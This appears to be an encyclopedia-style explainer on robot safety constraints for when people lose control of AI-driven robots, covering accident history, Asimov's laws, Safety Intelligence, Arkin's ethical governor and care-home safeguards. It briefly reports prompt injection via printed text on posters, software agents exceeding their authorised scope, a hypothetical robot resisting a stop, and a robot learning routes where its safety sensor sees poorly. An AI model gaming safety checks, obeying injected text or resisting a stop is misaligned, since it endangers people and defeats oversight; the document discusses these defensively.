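# Building safety constraints into robots in case people lose control of them

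## What does it mean to lose control of a robot?

Robot safety engineering is the practice of keeping machines that move under their own power from hurting people. For most of its history it has dealt with industrial arms, mainly through fences, switches and training. Since the 2000s some researchers have argued that robots with artificial intelligence (AI) also need programming that is dedicated to safety alone and keeps working when nobody can direct, correct or stop the machine. The question has become more immediate as robots have moved out from behind fences. Companies are now fitting them with AI models related to those behind chatbots, putting them to work in warehouses, and planning to sell them for use in homes.

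### What a controller does

A robot's controller is the software that turns its goals and sensor readings into movements. It reads the cameras and joint sensors, compares the robot's position with its intended position, and sends a command to each motor. It may repeat this loop hundreds of times a second. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are setting up a research laboratory for the safety of robots and similar machines, divide the work of an intelligent robot into four layers: perceiving the surroundings, understanding the situation and the task, planning, and turning the plan into physical action. An error in one layer can affect every layer after it. If the perception layer registers a glass door as open space, the planner will route the robot through it and the motors will carry out that plan exactly.

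People program nearly every movement of a traditional factory robot in advance. In 1984, one robot at a Michigan plant took a casting out of a die-cast machine, dipped it in a quench tank and fed it into a trimming press. The cycle had 27 programmed steps and took about a minute, according to *Occupational Fatality Associated with a Robot*, an accident report from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. *How Industrial Robot Safety Was Written In Blood* (Posch, 2026) describes such machines as fairly simple. The arm swings from its start position to its end position regardless of what is in between, unless the designers have added protection. This is dangerous for anyone nearby, but predictable, so an engineer can read all 27 steps, work out how far the arm can swing, and put a fence beyond its reach.

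Developers create a learned controller by tuning a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers, until its outputs fit a large set of examples. Nobody writes out the controller's steps. Many newer robots use a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data and reused for many tasks. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways a robot can use such a model. The model can identify what the cameras pick up, including objects that are new to the robot. It can also plan. Given a request for a bottle of water from the kitchen, for example, a language model assembles a sequence of ready-made skills, such as moving to a place or grabbing an object. Or it can handle the whole process, as a vision-language-action model does when it takes in images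 and an instruction and produces robot actions. OpenVLA, one such model, has 7 billion adjustable numbers, which its developers tuned on a large collection of robot demonstrations.

Engineers can read the plan from a planner with a skill library because it is a list of named skills, but a model that turns camera images directly into robot actions produces no such list.

A Wall Street Journal report, republished in 2026 by the Indian business newspaper Mint, contrasted "deterministic" factory robots with "probabilistic" ones that run on AI. These words are slightly misleading, because a trained network can give the same output every time it gets the same input. But a camera almost never delivers the same image twice, and nobody has written down what the robot should do for each one, so people learn how the controller behaves mostly by trying it. Kim and colleagues report that these models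 remain brittle in conditions unlike their training, where they place objects wrongly, detect things that are not there, and give confidence levels that match their accuracy poorly.

### Four forms of loss of control

People lose control of a robot when those responsible for it cannot direct, correct or stop it in time to prevent harm. A stop button across the room does not help someone the robot's arm will reach in half a second. A loose cable can be enough to cause loss of control, so the robot does not have to rebel. A robot that injures someone on its owner's orders is still under control.

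Control can go in four ways:

1. The link to the operator fails. A remotely driven inspection robot loses its radio signal in a tunnel and keeps rolling on the last command it received.
2. A part or a program fails. A knee joint stops responding on a two-legged robot that weighs 176 pounds (80 kg), and the machine starts to topple.
3. The learned controller does something nobody intended. A household robot, told to clear the kitchen table, puts a soft toy on a hot stove.
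4. The robot follows someone with no right to command it, or works against the people trying to stop it. A stranger holds up a printed sign, and the robot treats the text as an instruction from its owner.

The tunnel robot is an invented example. The toy on the stove is also invented, although Kim and colleagues cite a ban on this as the sort of rule a home robot would need. The knee joint example comes from Neura Robotics, a German manufacturer whose founder told the Wall Street Journal how the company designed its humanoid (a robot with a roughly human shape) to cope with such a fault. The printed sign is closest to a demonstrated attack. Alt and colleagues describe trials in which researchers got past real robots' language-based safeguards by putting text on posters and bags. The trick kept working in these trials under different lighting and from different distances and angles.

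These forms need separate treatment because they disable different safeguards. When the radio link drops, the robot itself may be working perfectly, but every safeguard that relies on a distant person stops working. A broken sensor may be the one that a safeguard was using. If a learned controller misjudges a scene, no fault alarm goes off, because all the components are working and all the messages are arriving. The software may be unable to tell an impostor's command from a legitimate one. Fixing one problem can also worsen another. A permanent network connection lets the owner stop a robot remotely, but Alt and colleagues point out that keeping whole fleets connected in this way creates security risks.

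A robot that works against the people trying to stop it is the most speculative item on the list. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed several incidents in which software agents, which are AI programs that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, went beyond their authorised scope. No comparable case with a robot appears to be on record. The software incidents are also only indirect evidence, because exceeding an authorised scope is different from resisting a stop.

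### Why fences and training were enough in factories

The first person known to have died in a robot accident was Robert Williams, a 25-year-old worker at a Ford plant in Flat Rock, Michigan. In January 1979 he climbed to the third level of an automated storage system, where one-ton vehicles with mechanical arms fetched castings from the shelves. One struck him from behind and crushed him. Most accounts, including the Computer History Museum's *What Happened on January 25th*, date the accident to 25 January, but the Michigan Court of Appeals put it on 26 January in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc* (1987). His family claimed that the machine had no safety mechanisms, not even a noise to warn workers that it was near. A jury ordered the manufacturer, Litton, to pay them $10 million, but Litton later settled for less without admitting negligence.

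Litton then tried to recover the money from Ford. According to Levin's (1989) opinion for the Michigan Supreme Court in *Williams v. Litton Systems, Inc*, Litton asserted that Ford had agreed to train its employees well and to keep them out of the storage area unless the lock-out system was on. (A lock-out keeps a machine from moving while someone is working on it.) The courts rejected the claim on indemnity law, without deciding whether Ford had done these things. The arrangement Litton described relied on trained workers and a machine that could not move, and it had no provision for a person and a moving machine in the same space.

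Kenji Urada, a 37-year-old maintenance worker, died on 4 July 1981 at a Kawasaki Heavy Industries plant in Akashi, Japan. He was trying to repair a robot surrounded by a fence, and unhooking the fence would have cut the robot's power. Posch writes that Urada climbed over the fence instead and accidentally set the robot's arm moving. The arm crushed him. His colleagues did not know how to use the controls or that opening the fence would shut the robot off, so they could only watch until someone managed to power it down.

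Williams died more than two years before Urada, but a news agency reported Urada's death as the first on record in December 1981. Weng, Chen and Sun also call it the first; they later coined the name Safety Intelligence for restrictions on a robot's AI whose sole purpose is safety. Williams's death should only be called the first known, because someone in Japan may have died earlier. In 1987 a Japanese official told the Associated Press, in *Japan Workers Killed by Industrial Robots*, that ten people had died in such accidents in Japan over the previous nine years, a period that starts at about 1978. The CDC described a 1984 death at the Michigan die-casting plant as the first documented one in the United States. It did not mention Williams's death at Ford, perhaps because its investigators did not count a storage vehicle as an industrial robot.

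Urada's accident was a loss of control, since the people around him could not stop the machine in time, but it fits none of the four forms well. No link had dropped, nothing is known to have broken at the moment he died, no learned controller was involved, and the arm moved because someone had operated it. The people there did not know one fact about the fence. A higher fence and better training directly address the problem, and after the accident man-high fences went up around the plant's two remaining robots.

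So cages and trained staff suited the way factory robots usually hurt people, but they were far from perfect. The man who died in 1984 had 15 years' experience in die-casting and had taken a one-week course on the robot about a month before. He still went over, under or around a safety rail, and the robot pinned him against a steel pole that was there to restrict the arm's movement. His employer replaced the rail with a chain-link fence. In surveys that the CDC cited at the time, unauthorised entry accounted for 11.2% of non-fatal robot injuries in Japan and 5.1% in Sweden. The largest share in both countries happened during programming or repair, when people have a reason to be close to the machine. Six of the ten deaths in Japan followed unexpected robot movements, such as a turn to the left instead of the right.

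The remedies of the period changed the workplace more than the robot. In 1984 the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health advised doing as much fault-finding as possible from outside the robot's range, and having a second worker present to switch the robot off whenever someone had to go in. *A NIOSH flashback*, in the trade magazine ISHN, reprinted this advice. None of these measures required the robot to recognise a human being. Fences also added no complexity to the robot, because they work by limiting where people go.

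A robot can also leave the area meant to keep it apart from people. A lawsuit reported by Courthouse News alleges that a production-line robot moved out of its own section into the one where Wanda Holbrook was working and crushed her head while trying to place a part.

### What changes when robots work among people

When no fence separates a robot from people, its safety limits must be built into the robot itself. The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, was already asking for something similar in 1985. Reuters reported in *Robots May Imperil Safety, Group Warns* that the agency blamed most robot mishaps on human error but also wanted designers to build protective features into every robot.

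A safety constraint is a limit on what a robot may do, whatever its task. For example, a robot arm might have to slow to a crawl while anyone is within its reach, whether it is packing boxes or wiping tables, and even if someone orders it to hurry. When a robot cannot safely continue its task, its constraints should bring it to a condition that engineers call the safe state. For an arm bolted to a factory floor, this usually means standing still with the power off, but a two-legged robot would fall over without power, possibly onto someone.

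An emergency stop is a manual control that halts a machine and overrides its other functions. It works only if someone notices the danger, knows where the control is and reaches it in time. Urada's co-workers saw the danger but did not know how to stop the robot, although they worked in the same plant. Customers in a shop or patients in a hospital are likely to know even less about how to stop one.

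Functional safety is the engineering discipline of making protective functions work with a stated, very low rate of dangerous failure. For a fence-gate switch that cuts a robot's power, an engineer asks how often the switch might stick without anyone noticing, adds a second one, has the circuit compare the two, and calculates how often both could still fail together. The engineer can calculate this because a switch can fail in only a few familiar ways. Nobody has a comparable list for a network with billions of adjustable numbers. The difference between fixed and learned controllers therefore matters greatly for safety, because the established method for showing that a protective function can be trusted does not carry over easily to one that consists of such a network.

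When robots work among people, contact also stops being a simple sign that something has gone wrong, because a robot that helps a patient out of bed has to touch them. According to Alt and colleagues, existing standards aim to prevent collisions above a critical force, so most jobs that involve contact still need fences or similar equipment. They say that specifying which movements are safe for a robot in a kitchen with a child is an open problem, because there are too many possible situations to list. Robots are also harder to stop when they are spread across many sites. In a factory the power switch is a few steps away, but shutting down a deployed fleet could mean visiting warehouses, hospitals and private homes in person.

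Losing control of humanoid robots has done very little harm so far, if the manufacturers are right. They told the Wall Street Journal in 2026 that they knew of nobody whom one of their robots had seriously hurt or killed, though one had kicked a small child during a performance in China. The makers have an interest in saying so, and the record is short because humanoids are only starting to enter workplaces. Some of that record also comes from robots that are still kept apart from people. For example, humanoids made by the American company Agility work in an auto-parts factory inside a Plexiglas cage.

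## Who proposed dedicated safety programming, and what did they propose?

Isaac Asimov, an American science fiction writer, published the best-known early proposal for safety limits built into a robot. He drew up his Three Laws of Robotics with his editor, John W. Campbell, in 1940, and they first appeared in print in 1942, in the short story "Runaround". Put briefly, they are:

1. A robot may not injure a person, or let one come to harm by doing nothing.
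2. A robot must obey people's orders, unless that would break the First Law.
3. A robot must protect itself, unless that would break the First or Second Law.

*Asimov's Laws of Robotics* (Clarke, 1993) explains that Asimov's fictional engineers build these laws into the circuits of each robot's brain, so the robot is physically unable to break them. The laws are safety constraints, but Asimov needed them to go wrong. He wrote that they had "just enough ambiguity" to supply the conflicts for new stories, and he was relieved that he could always find another angle in their 61 words.

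In "Runaround", a man on Mercury casually orders a robot to fetch selenium from a pool. The robot was expensive, so its makers strengthened its Third Law, which requires it to protect itself. There is danger near the pool, and at a certain distance the weak order and the strong self-protection balance. The robot then runs in circles around the pool while the two men who need the selenium run out of time. Other plots depend on how a robot interprets a single word. Clarke describes a robot told to pull a bar "firmly". It is much stronger than the man who gave the order, so it bends the bar and ruins the controls. Another robot reads minds and counts hurt feelings as injury, so it tells people what they want to hear.

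Engineers have known since the 1960s how to build a more modest limit, called guarded motion, into real robots. A person drives the robot, and onboard software blocks any move that would hit an obstacle, break a speed limit or cross a boundary. The software works with distances and speeds and needs no concept of harm. But manufacturers had not widely adopted guarded motion by 2009, perhaps mainly because the extra sensors cost money.

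### Safety Intelligence

Yueh-Hsuan Weng, Chien-Hsun Chen and Chuen-Tsai Sun, three researchers in Taiwan, argued in *The Legal Crisis of Next Generation Robots* (2007), presented at a conference on AI and law, that the regulations for industrial robots would stop being effective once robots could adapt to complex surroundings and act autonomously. In *Toward the Human-Robot Co-Existence Society* (2009), they noted that officials in Japan, South Korea and other countries expected people and robots to be living side by side by 2030.

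They called the new hazard open-texture risk. In the philosophy of law, a rule has an open texture if its words have a clear core meaning but no clear boundary. The standard example, from the British philosopher H. L. A. Hart, is a ban on vehicles in a park. The ban covers a car, but people can argue about a bicycle or a toy car, and whoever wrote the rule may never have thought of either. A court can take months to settle such a question, but a robot may have only a fraction of a second and could injure someone if it answers wrongly.

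A home robot might have a rule against leaving dangerous objects within a child's reach. A kitchen knife is clearly dangerous, but a grape is a snack for a ten-year-old and can choke a toddler. Whoever wrote the rule may have been thinking only of blades, chemicals and hot pans. The die-casting robot in Michigan didn't have this problem, because an engineer could check its every movement in advance.

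Safety Intelligence was the authors' response to this risk, and it combines several measures.

One proposal lets the operator limit a robot's autonomy when nobody can guarantee that it will behave correctly, for instance by confining it to one room or approving each step. This helps in situations that the rules do not cover, but only while an operator is watching and can reach the robot. It would not help if the robot lost its radio signal in a tunnel. A complete defence against loss of control therefore also requires the robot to be able to limit its own autonomy.

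The proposal also included rules that apply before an accident, such as design standards, and rules that apply afterwards, such as liability law, which settles who pays. Both are needed because design standards will miss some situations, and compensation comes too late to prevent the injury.

Finally, they wanted some of the law to exist as program code, which they called Legal Machine Language. Such code would work like a speed limiter, which stops a car from going any faster, rather than a road sign, which the driver can ignore. In *Safety Intelligence and Legal Machine Language*, Weng, Chen and Sun (2019) proposed a version that uses non-verbal information from the robot's sensors and actuators (the motors and other parts that move it) to protect both people and robots. Roboticists would have to design a reflex system modelled on nerves, and legal scholars to define what counts as safe.

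A person pulls their hand back from a hot pan before thinking about it. A robot with a similar reflex might open its fingers whenever the force on them exceeded a fixed limit, whatever its planning software had commanded. The robot would not have to interpret a word like "harm", but someone would have to choose the limit and decide whether it should be the same for an adult's wrist and a baby's. This moves the problem of drawing the boundary from the robot to the people who write the rule, which is an improvement because they have time to think and can look at injury data, though they cannot foresee everything. Some harms also cannot be detected from force or heat, such as a robot giving a patient someone else's pills.

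### Three questions about Asimov's laws

Weng and colleagues doubted that a model based on the Three Laws could ever be a suitable foundation for robot safety. They raised questions about moral standing, formality and regulation.

The question about moral standing is whether a robot can have duties. People hold each other to account by asking for explanations, judging them and imposing consequences, and they make decisions knowing that this may happen. A robot that runs on a language model can produce an explanation, but it does not take part in this process as a person does. This is a good reason not to blame the robot for an accident, but a much weaker objection to using the laws as a design specification. An elevator does not need moral standing to be built so that it cannot move while its doors are open.

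The harder test is whether anyone can make a rule in ordinary language exact enough for a machine to follow. In *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk*, a survey of proposals for controlling very capable AI, Sotala and Yampolskiy (2015) write that the Three Laws are too ambiguous to implement, but would contradict each other in many situations if someone defined them with complete accuracy. The First Law can even contradict itself. If "injure" covers every wound, a surgical robot may not cut open a patient with appendicitis, but it also may not let the patient die.

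The word "human" is also a problem. Clarke points out that a designer could program a robot to identify human beings by skin colour, height or accent. The robot could then obey the First Law and still hurt anyone the designer had left out. In one of Asimov's novels, a character recognises that the laws "might be whatever those who design robots define them to be".

In 2009, critics could also object that robots were bad at recognising people and following open-ended conversation. That objection is much weaker now that language models can turn a spoken request into a plan, and some developers have returned to giving robots lists of rules in ordinary language, known as robot constitutions. But better comprehension mostly helps robots apply a rule in clear cases. People who understand the word "vehicle" still disagree about whether a toy car is one. Formal definitions of harm also have problems.

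The question about regulation is whether society should control robots by building moral laws into them at all. Laws for people mostly work through consequences. A person can break a rule in an emergency, and a court can decide later that the rule did not fit the case. Code prevents the act itself, which is desirable when nobody can reach the robot in time, but it also means nobody can make an exception on the spot. A robot with a fixed rule against touching strangers will not catch an old man who trips beside it. Asimov's First Law would make the robot catch him, but the robot would have to judge what counts as harm.

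The combination that Weng and colleagues proposed handles this better than the Three Laws, which include no procedure for changing them. Liability claims show where the code has failed, and the makers can then change it.

### Programmed norms and a robot's own values

Weng and colleagues distinguished norms that people program into a robot from values that a robot forms for itself. With programmed norms, people remain the only source of values in society. They may write bad rules, but they can read, debate and replace them. A robot that formed its own values might disagree with a rule, and its makers could not settle the disagreement by citing the written rules.

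This distinction led Weng and colleagues to consider a ban on machines with human-level intelligence. According to Sotala and Yampolskiy, the group thought such machines would force society to move from human-centred values to two sets of values, human and robot. The group wanted to keep the machines from being built, at least until someone had found a way to handle conflicts between the two sets. Their position is also an argument against the Three Laws, because a robot would need something close to human-level intelligence to weigh harm to one person against harm to another, or to decide whose orders are legitimate.

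Sotala and Yampolskiy do not consider such bans viable. They know of no case in which people permanently gave up a technology with so many uses. They also cite arguments that a ban would drive the work to other countries and that no clear line separates safe from dangerous research.

Learned controllers also blur the distinction between programmed norms and a robot's own values. Nobody writes out their norms, but such a network has not necessarily reflected on its values and adopted some of its own. A learned habit of reaching across people to save time, for example, is neither a programmed norm nor a value in the sense that worried Weng and colleagues. The operator's power and the reflexes they proposed could still limit such a robot, but people could not inspect its norms by reading them, as Weng and colleagues had hoped.

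### Arkin's ethical governor

In the same years, the US Army funded a working prototype of a dedicated constraint. Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed it for armed robots. Arkin, in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, put forward the hypothesis that intelligent robots could behave more ethically in battle than people currently do. He called the component an ethical governor, after the device that kept James Watt's steam engines within a safe range of speeds. It works like this:

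1. The robot's controller proposes an action, such as firing at a target. The governor sits between the controller and the actuators, so the proposal has no effect yet.
2. Software converts sensor readings, maps and mission data into statements that are true or false, for example that the target is near a medical facility. It repeats this for every proposal.
3. The governor retrieves the rules in force. One store holds the laws of war, and changing these requires special two-key permission. Another holds the rules of engagement for the current mission.
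4. The governor checks the prohibitions. If even one applies, it blocks the action.
5. It then checks the obligations, which are rules that call for lethal force. If none applies, it also blocks the action.
6. If the action has passed both checks, the governor looks for the weapon and firing position that would stop the target with the least damage to the surroundings. If no acceptable combination exists, the robot does not fire.

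With prohibitions F₁ to Fₘ and obligations O₁ to Oₙ, the fourth and fifth steps amount to one condition:

(not F₁) and … and (not Fₘ) and (O₁ or … or Oₙ)

The governor blocks a shot if even one rule prohibits it, and does not allow a shot merely because no rule prohibits it. After blocking an action, the governor sends the planning software the rules that prevented it, so that the robot or its commander can choose another action. Meanwhile, the robot continues its mission without firing.

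The planner can be as complicated as its designers like, because the governor checks only the planner's output. A person can also read the rules, one of which prohibits an attack if the system has identified the target and the target is close to a cultural landmark.

The same rule shows the governor's main weakness. If the landmark is missing from the map and the cameras do not detect it, the governor treats the target as not being near a landmark. The prohibition then does not apply, and the robot may fire at a man standing beside a medieval church. The governor has applied the rule correctly to a wrong description of the scene. Arkin's team acknowledged that accurate target identification was a major assumption of their work, and they built the prototype in simulation software, where a program supplies the scene. The governor also lets an operator override rules. This may be unavoidable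 in a weapon, but a rule that someone can switch off for a particular mission no longer limits the robot in every task.

Arkin told Weng in an interview for Robohub, a robotics news site, that he believed the approach could extend to service robots and that his group had already developed a version for health care. Blocking actions is harder in health care because a care robot that stops halfway through lifting a patient out of bed may drop the patient, whereas an armed robot that does not fire has usually avoided the harm the governor is meant to prevent.

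### Rules for makers and users

Several of the sharpest critics of Asimov's laws objected to addressing rules to robots in the first place. In 2010 two British research councils, including the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), brought together a group of specialists in technology, law, the arts and social science. Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, formally published the rules that the group had drafted:

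1. Nobody should design robots solely or mainly as weapons, except for national security.
2. People are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with the law, including the law on privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their makers should use processes that assure safety and security.
4. Makers should not use the illusion of feelings or intentions to exploit vulnerable users.
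5. It should be possible to find out who is legally responsible for any robot.

Boden and colleagues had practical objections to Asimov's laws, asking, for example, how a robot could know every way a person might come to harm. Their most important objection was that the laws treat robots as if they were people, when any law should govern the people who design and use robots. Bryson (2016) explains in *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics* that the group worried a company or government could exploit people's eagerness to identify with machines by presenting a robot as responsible for an injury.

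The principles still leave room for built-in constraints. The group wrote that people can design robots' actions to obey human laws, and it mentioned off-switches as something designers could consider. An earlier draft protected the right of owners and manufacturers to give robots "self-defence" capabilities, but the group deleted the phrase because it did not think a robot should ever carry weapons to protect itself.

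Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics*, replied that safety is only a minimum ethical goal and that the principles needed to specify it further. She also saw a problem with their central claim that people are responsible and robots are not, since it implies that every robot that takes over a person's job replaces someone responsible with something that is not. A nurse lifting a patient can answer for what she does if the patient starts to slip. If a robot does the lifting, the responsible people may be an engineer who left the company years ago and a hospital manager on another floor.

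Robin Murphy and David Woods, two American engineers, proposed three alternative laws in 2009. Under their first law, people may not deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and robot meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Their second requires a robot to respond to people as appropriate for their roles, so it might ignore a hacker or ask for a supervisor's confirmation. Their third requires a robot to have enough autonomy to protect itself, provided control passes smoothly between the robot and people. Woods complained in Ohio State University's *Want Responsible Robotics?* (2009) that the usual cultural view of robots was "anti-people, pro-robot".

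Murphy and Woods argued that after an accident people will look for whoever set the robot up badly or failed to stop it, and that designers cannot excuse themselves by calling the event unpredictable. For example, nobody can say when a particular radio link will drop, but designers know that some will and should prepare the robot for it. They also thought that a person should not always have complete control. In some aircraft, software may prevent the pilot from overriding commands that keep the plane within safe limits, because the pilot has too little time to react.

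The IEEE Computer Society's *Bridging the Ethical Gap* (2016) criticizes these alternative laws for assuming, as Asimov's do, that a robot can make moral decisions. The objection fits the second alternative law best, because a robot that responds to people according to their roles has to work out who has which role. It does not fit the first, which imposes a duty only on people.

Legal duties have to fall on people because a robot cannot pay compensation or redesign itself after an accident. To fulfil those duties, the maker has to build in something that can stop a moving arm. So although the EPSRC group and the supporters of Safety Intelligence disagree about whom the rules should address, they could still approve the same force limit on the same arm.

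### Safety in the machine's aims

Some researchers who study risks from advanced AI have a deeper objection to a separate safety component. They worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform at or above human level in a wide range of fields, including new ones. Sotala and Yampolskiy divide proposals for designing such systems safely into external and internal constraints. External constraints restrict a system from the outside to limit the damage it can do, for example by cutting off its access to the world. Internal constraints are part of the system's design, usually motivations that lead it to act in ways that benefit people.

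The survey found broad agreement that external constraints might buy time with less advanced systems but would be useless against one far more intelligent than its guards. Such a system could find gaps in the restrictions or persuade someone to lift them, whereas a machine with safe aims would have no reason to look for gaps. External constraints also make a system less useful, so some owners will be tempted to leave them out.

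Arkin's governor is part of the robot, and it can block a shot the planner proposes without changing what the planner is trying to achieve. If the planner also learns from experience, this could cause trouble even in a robot much less intelligent than a human. For example, a warehouse robot might get a higher score for faster deliveries and have a separate component that stops it when a sensor detects someone within a metre. Training might favour routes on which the sensor has a poor view, because the robot would be stopped less often and score higher. This could happen without the robot understanding the safety component.

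Safe aims are very hard to produce, though. Sotala and Yampolskiy warn that people cannot easily specify human values in full. Rewarding a system for good behaviour does not solve this, because the system may behave well in every test and still act differently in a new situation. Of the approaches that start from an explicit account of ethics, Sotala and Yampolskiy thought the most promising was to build systems that learn what people value, but many questions about whether this could work were still open. An inspector also has no reliable way to work out a large neural network's aims from its adjustable numbers, whereas anyone with a force gauge can check whether a robot arm pushes harder than its limit.

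The case against external constraints is much weaker for today's warehouse robots than for a superintelligent machine. A limit in the motor electronics works however clever the planner is, as long as the planner cannot change the electronics or get a person to change them. Sotala and Yampolskiy themselves see value in confining a system as a first line of defence. The case for safe aims is strongest for harms that no simple limit can prevent, such as giving someone the wrong pills, because the danger comes from the robot's choice of action.

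### Robots as tools

The Japanese roboticist Shigeo Hirose thought that robots should remain tools, without the autonomy that would make them need moral laws. A designer who follows this advice gives a robot narrow jobs and leaves decisions about people to humans. The robot then rarely has to apply a rule that is open to interpretation, and it is easier to establish who decided what after an accident.

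Keeping robots as tools gives up most of what makes the new ones attractive. A household robot that has to ask before every unfamiliar step saves its owner little work, and a person who cannot get out of bed may need help when nobody is there for the robot to ask. Tools also depend on the people who use them. The inspection robot in the tunnel is a tool in Hirose's sense, but it still needs a built-in rule to stop when its radio link drops.

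## What would the constraints have to cover?

Imagine a care home where a two-legged humanoid weighing 80 kg brings residents water, returns trays to the kitchen and moves laundry. Staff send it jobs from a tablet over the building's wireless network, and residents can ask it for things aloud. A foundation model plans its errands and turns camera images into movements. Care homes already use similar machines. At the Shenzhen Nursing Home in China, a wheeled humanoid delivers items, folds clothes and tidies tabletops, according to *How large is China’s companion robot market?*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

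The robot has 40 joules of kinetic energy at a walking pace of one metre per second, about as much as a 4 kg weight dropped from one metre. Many residents are frail, and some cannot get out of its way. All four forms of loss of control could happen here. The network might drop out behind the lift shaft, or a knee sensor might stick. The model might classify a walking frame as clutter, leading the robot to carry it out of its owner's reach. A visitor might tell the robot to bring medicines from the trolley.

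| The constraints must | Link to staff fails | Part or program fails | Learned controller errs | Wrong person commands, or robot works against a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice it | Time the gap since the last signal | Time the software; compare joints with predictions | Check the scene and the planned action | Check who sent each command and whether a stop takes effect |
| Limit motion and force | Keep every limit on board | Tighten limits if a sensor is lost | Apply limits after the controller's output | Apply the same limits whoever gives the order |
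| Reach a safe state | Do so without instructions | Do so without the broken part | Do so without the learned controller | Do so despite orders to carry on |
| Keep the stop control working | Provide a button on the body | Give it separate wiring | Let it override the controller | Let anyone press it; keep it out of the controller's reach |
| Refuse commands from people without authority | Let stored permissions expire | Refuse new tasks if the identity check fails | Never let the model decide who is in charge | Check every command except a stop |
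| Survive software updates | Keep the old version if a download breaks off | Restore the last working version | Test the limits again with each new model | Accept only updates with a valid digital signature |
| Record what happened | Store the record on board | Keep recording on backup power | Save images, decisions and the model version | Save who gave each order and on what authority |

One mechanism can cover several of these entries. For example, a force limit in the motor electronics works the same way whether the network has dropped or a visitor is giving orders. Identity checks and updates have received less research attention. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with fewer on cybersecurity and standards.

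### The less obvious entries

A robot can notice that it has lost its connection and still fail to get help. *Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) describes a fictional case in which an elderly woman called Rose falls in her kitchen and her assistance robot does not raise the alarm. The robot had been losing its connection to the home's central hub on and off for a day. It asked aloud for help with the connection, but Rose probably did not understand the problem. The hub also carried data from the sensors that should have detected her fall. The alarm bracelet Rose had forgotten would not have worked either, because it used the same hub. The fictional investigators recommend a backup link over the mobile phone network, which the robot should use to alert a maintenance engineer instead of Rose.

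The sensors on Rose's robot were also faulty, almost certainly because the cleaner regularly wiped it down with disinfectant, as the retirement complex required. A care home would probably have a similar routine, so the constraints have to cover damage from ordinary work as well as rare defects.

The stop control needs different rules from other commands. Anyone who sees the robot about to step on a foot should be able to stop it, even a visitor or a child, because an identity check takes time and can fail. Restarting the robot can require a member of staff. A bored resident could then halt the robot several times a day, but late laundry matters less than having a button that everyone can use. It is harder to decide what a two-legged robot should do when someone presses the button.

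Software updates can undo working safeguards. Kim and colleagues argue that developers should be able to check and update the safety layer separately from the model, and that the two should not share parameters or training objectives, since a common flaw could make both fail at once. In the care home, a new model should therefore not come bundled with new force limits. Some monitors also depend on the internals of a particular network, so developers have to refit them whenever they retrain it. Attackers can also get in through updates. iTeh Standards' *Safety of machinery* (2026) describes a draft European standard for protecting machines' safety-related software from corruption. The draft covers secure interfaces and logs for tracing changes.

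A robot that walks into a resident may have lost a sensor, misread the scene or obeyed a visitor, and these causes can look the same after the accident. Winfield's group therefore wants robots to carry an "ethical black box", similar to an aircraft's flight recorder. It would store samples of the camera images and sound, the commands to the motors, the joint positions, the battery level, the network status and the AI's main decisions. *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) contains a draft open standard for such recorders.

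The length of the recording affects how much investigators can learn. Aircraft recorders typically keep 17 to 25 hours of data, and car recorders as little as 30 seconds. Rose's investigators had 24 hours, enough to see that the connection had been dropping and returning. With only the last 30 seconds, they would have seen little more than the robot wandering about. But a day of images and sound from residents' bedrooms is a serious privacy risk, so the home has to restrict who can open the record.

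### How could a robot detect a loss of control?

A lost link is the easiest form of lost control to detect. A base station could send the robot a short coded message ten times a second, and the robot would start its safe response if none arrived for half a second. At walking pace, the care-home robot would cover half a metre before it reacted. A shorter limit would reduce that distance, but brief network interruptions would stop the robot more often. The European Union's Machinery Regulation, which becomes mandatory after 20 January 2027 according to Onix's *EU Machinery Regulation*, requires remote-controlled machines to stop automatically if they detect no validation signal within a specified time.

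This signal does not detect the other three forms of lost control, because it keeps arriving when a knee sensor sticks, the model misjudges a scene, or a visitor gives orders. The base station also keeps transmitting while the nurse is at lunch, so the signal does not show that anyone is paying attention.

A watchdog timer detects frozen software. It is a small, separate circuit that counts down, and the main program has to reset it before it reaches zero, perhaps every 20 milliseconds. If the program freezes and misses a reset, the circuit starts the safe response by itself. A program that keeps running on time can still reset the timer even if its data is wrong, so the watchdog misses a stuck sensor, a lost communications link, a misjudged scene or a command from an impostor. Programmers can also defeat the watchdog by accident if they put the reset in a background routine that keeps running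 after the walking software has crashed.

A hold-to-run switch lets the robot move only while someone keeps it pressed. The robot stops if the person faints or lets go, and a radio version also stops it when the link drops. The switch helps with a broken part or a misjudged scene only if the person sees the danger in time, and it gives no protection if the wrong person is holding it. It also requires one member of staff for every moving robot, which removes most of the reason for buying one. According to The Straits Times' *‘You don’t feel so alone’*, a report on a robot-run eldercare centre in Beijing, one therapist there can operate three or four robots at once. A held switch makes more sense for a technician testing a robot's repaired leg.

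Mechanical faults often show up as a difference between predicted and actual motion. A physical model of the robot predicts where each joint should be after a command, and the software raises an alarm if, for several readings in a row,

|measured position − predicted position| > threshold

The difference between the predicted and actual joint positions grows if a joint wears out or the arm runs into somebody's shoulder. It also grows if the robot lifts a full jug that was modelled as empty, so the threshold has to allow for such errors. The check misses a lost link, and it misses wrong decisions that the robot carries out well, such as taking away the walking frame or fetching medicines for the visitor, because every joint is still where the model predicts.

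To detect wrong decisions by a learned controller, developers can measure how much the camera images, or the network's internal response to them, differ from the training data. But this difference is an imperfect sign of danger, since the robot may cope well with a new carpet and drop a cup it has handled a hundred times. Ahmed, Nag and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* that these controllers also fail in conditions like those they were trained on, because small errors in movement add up.

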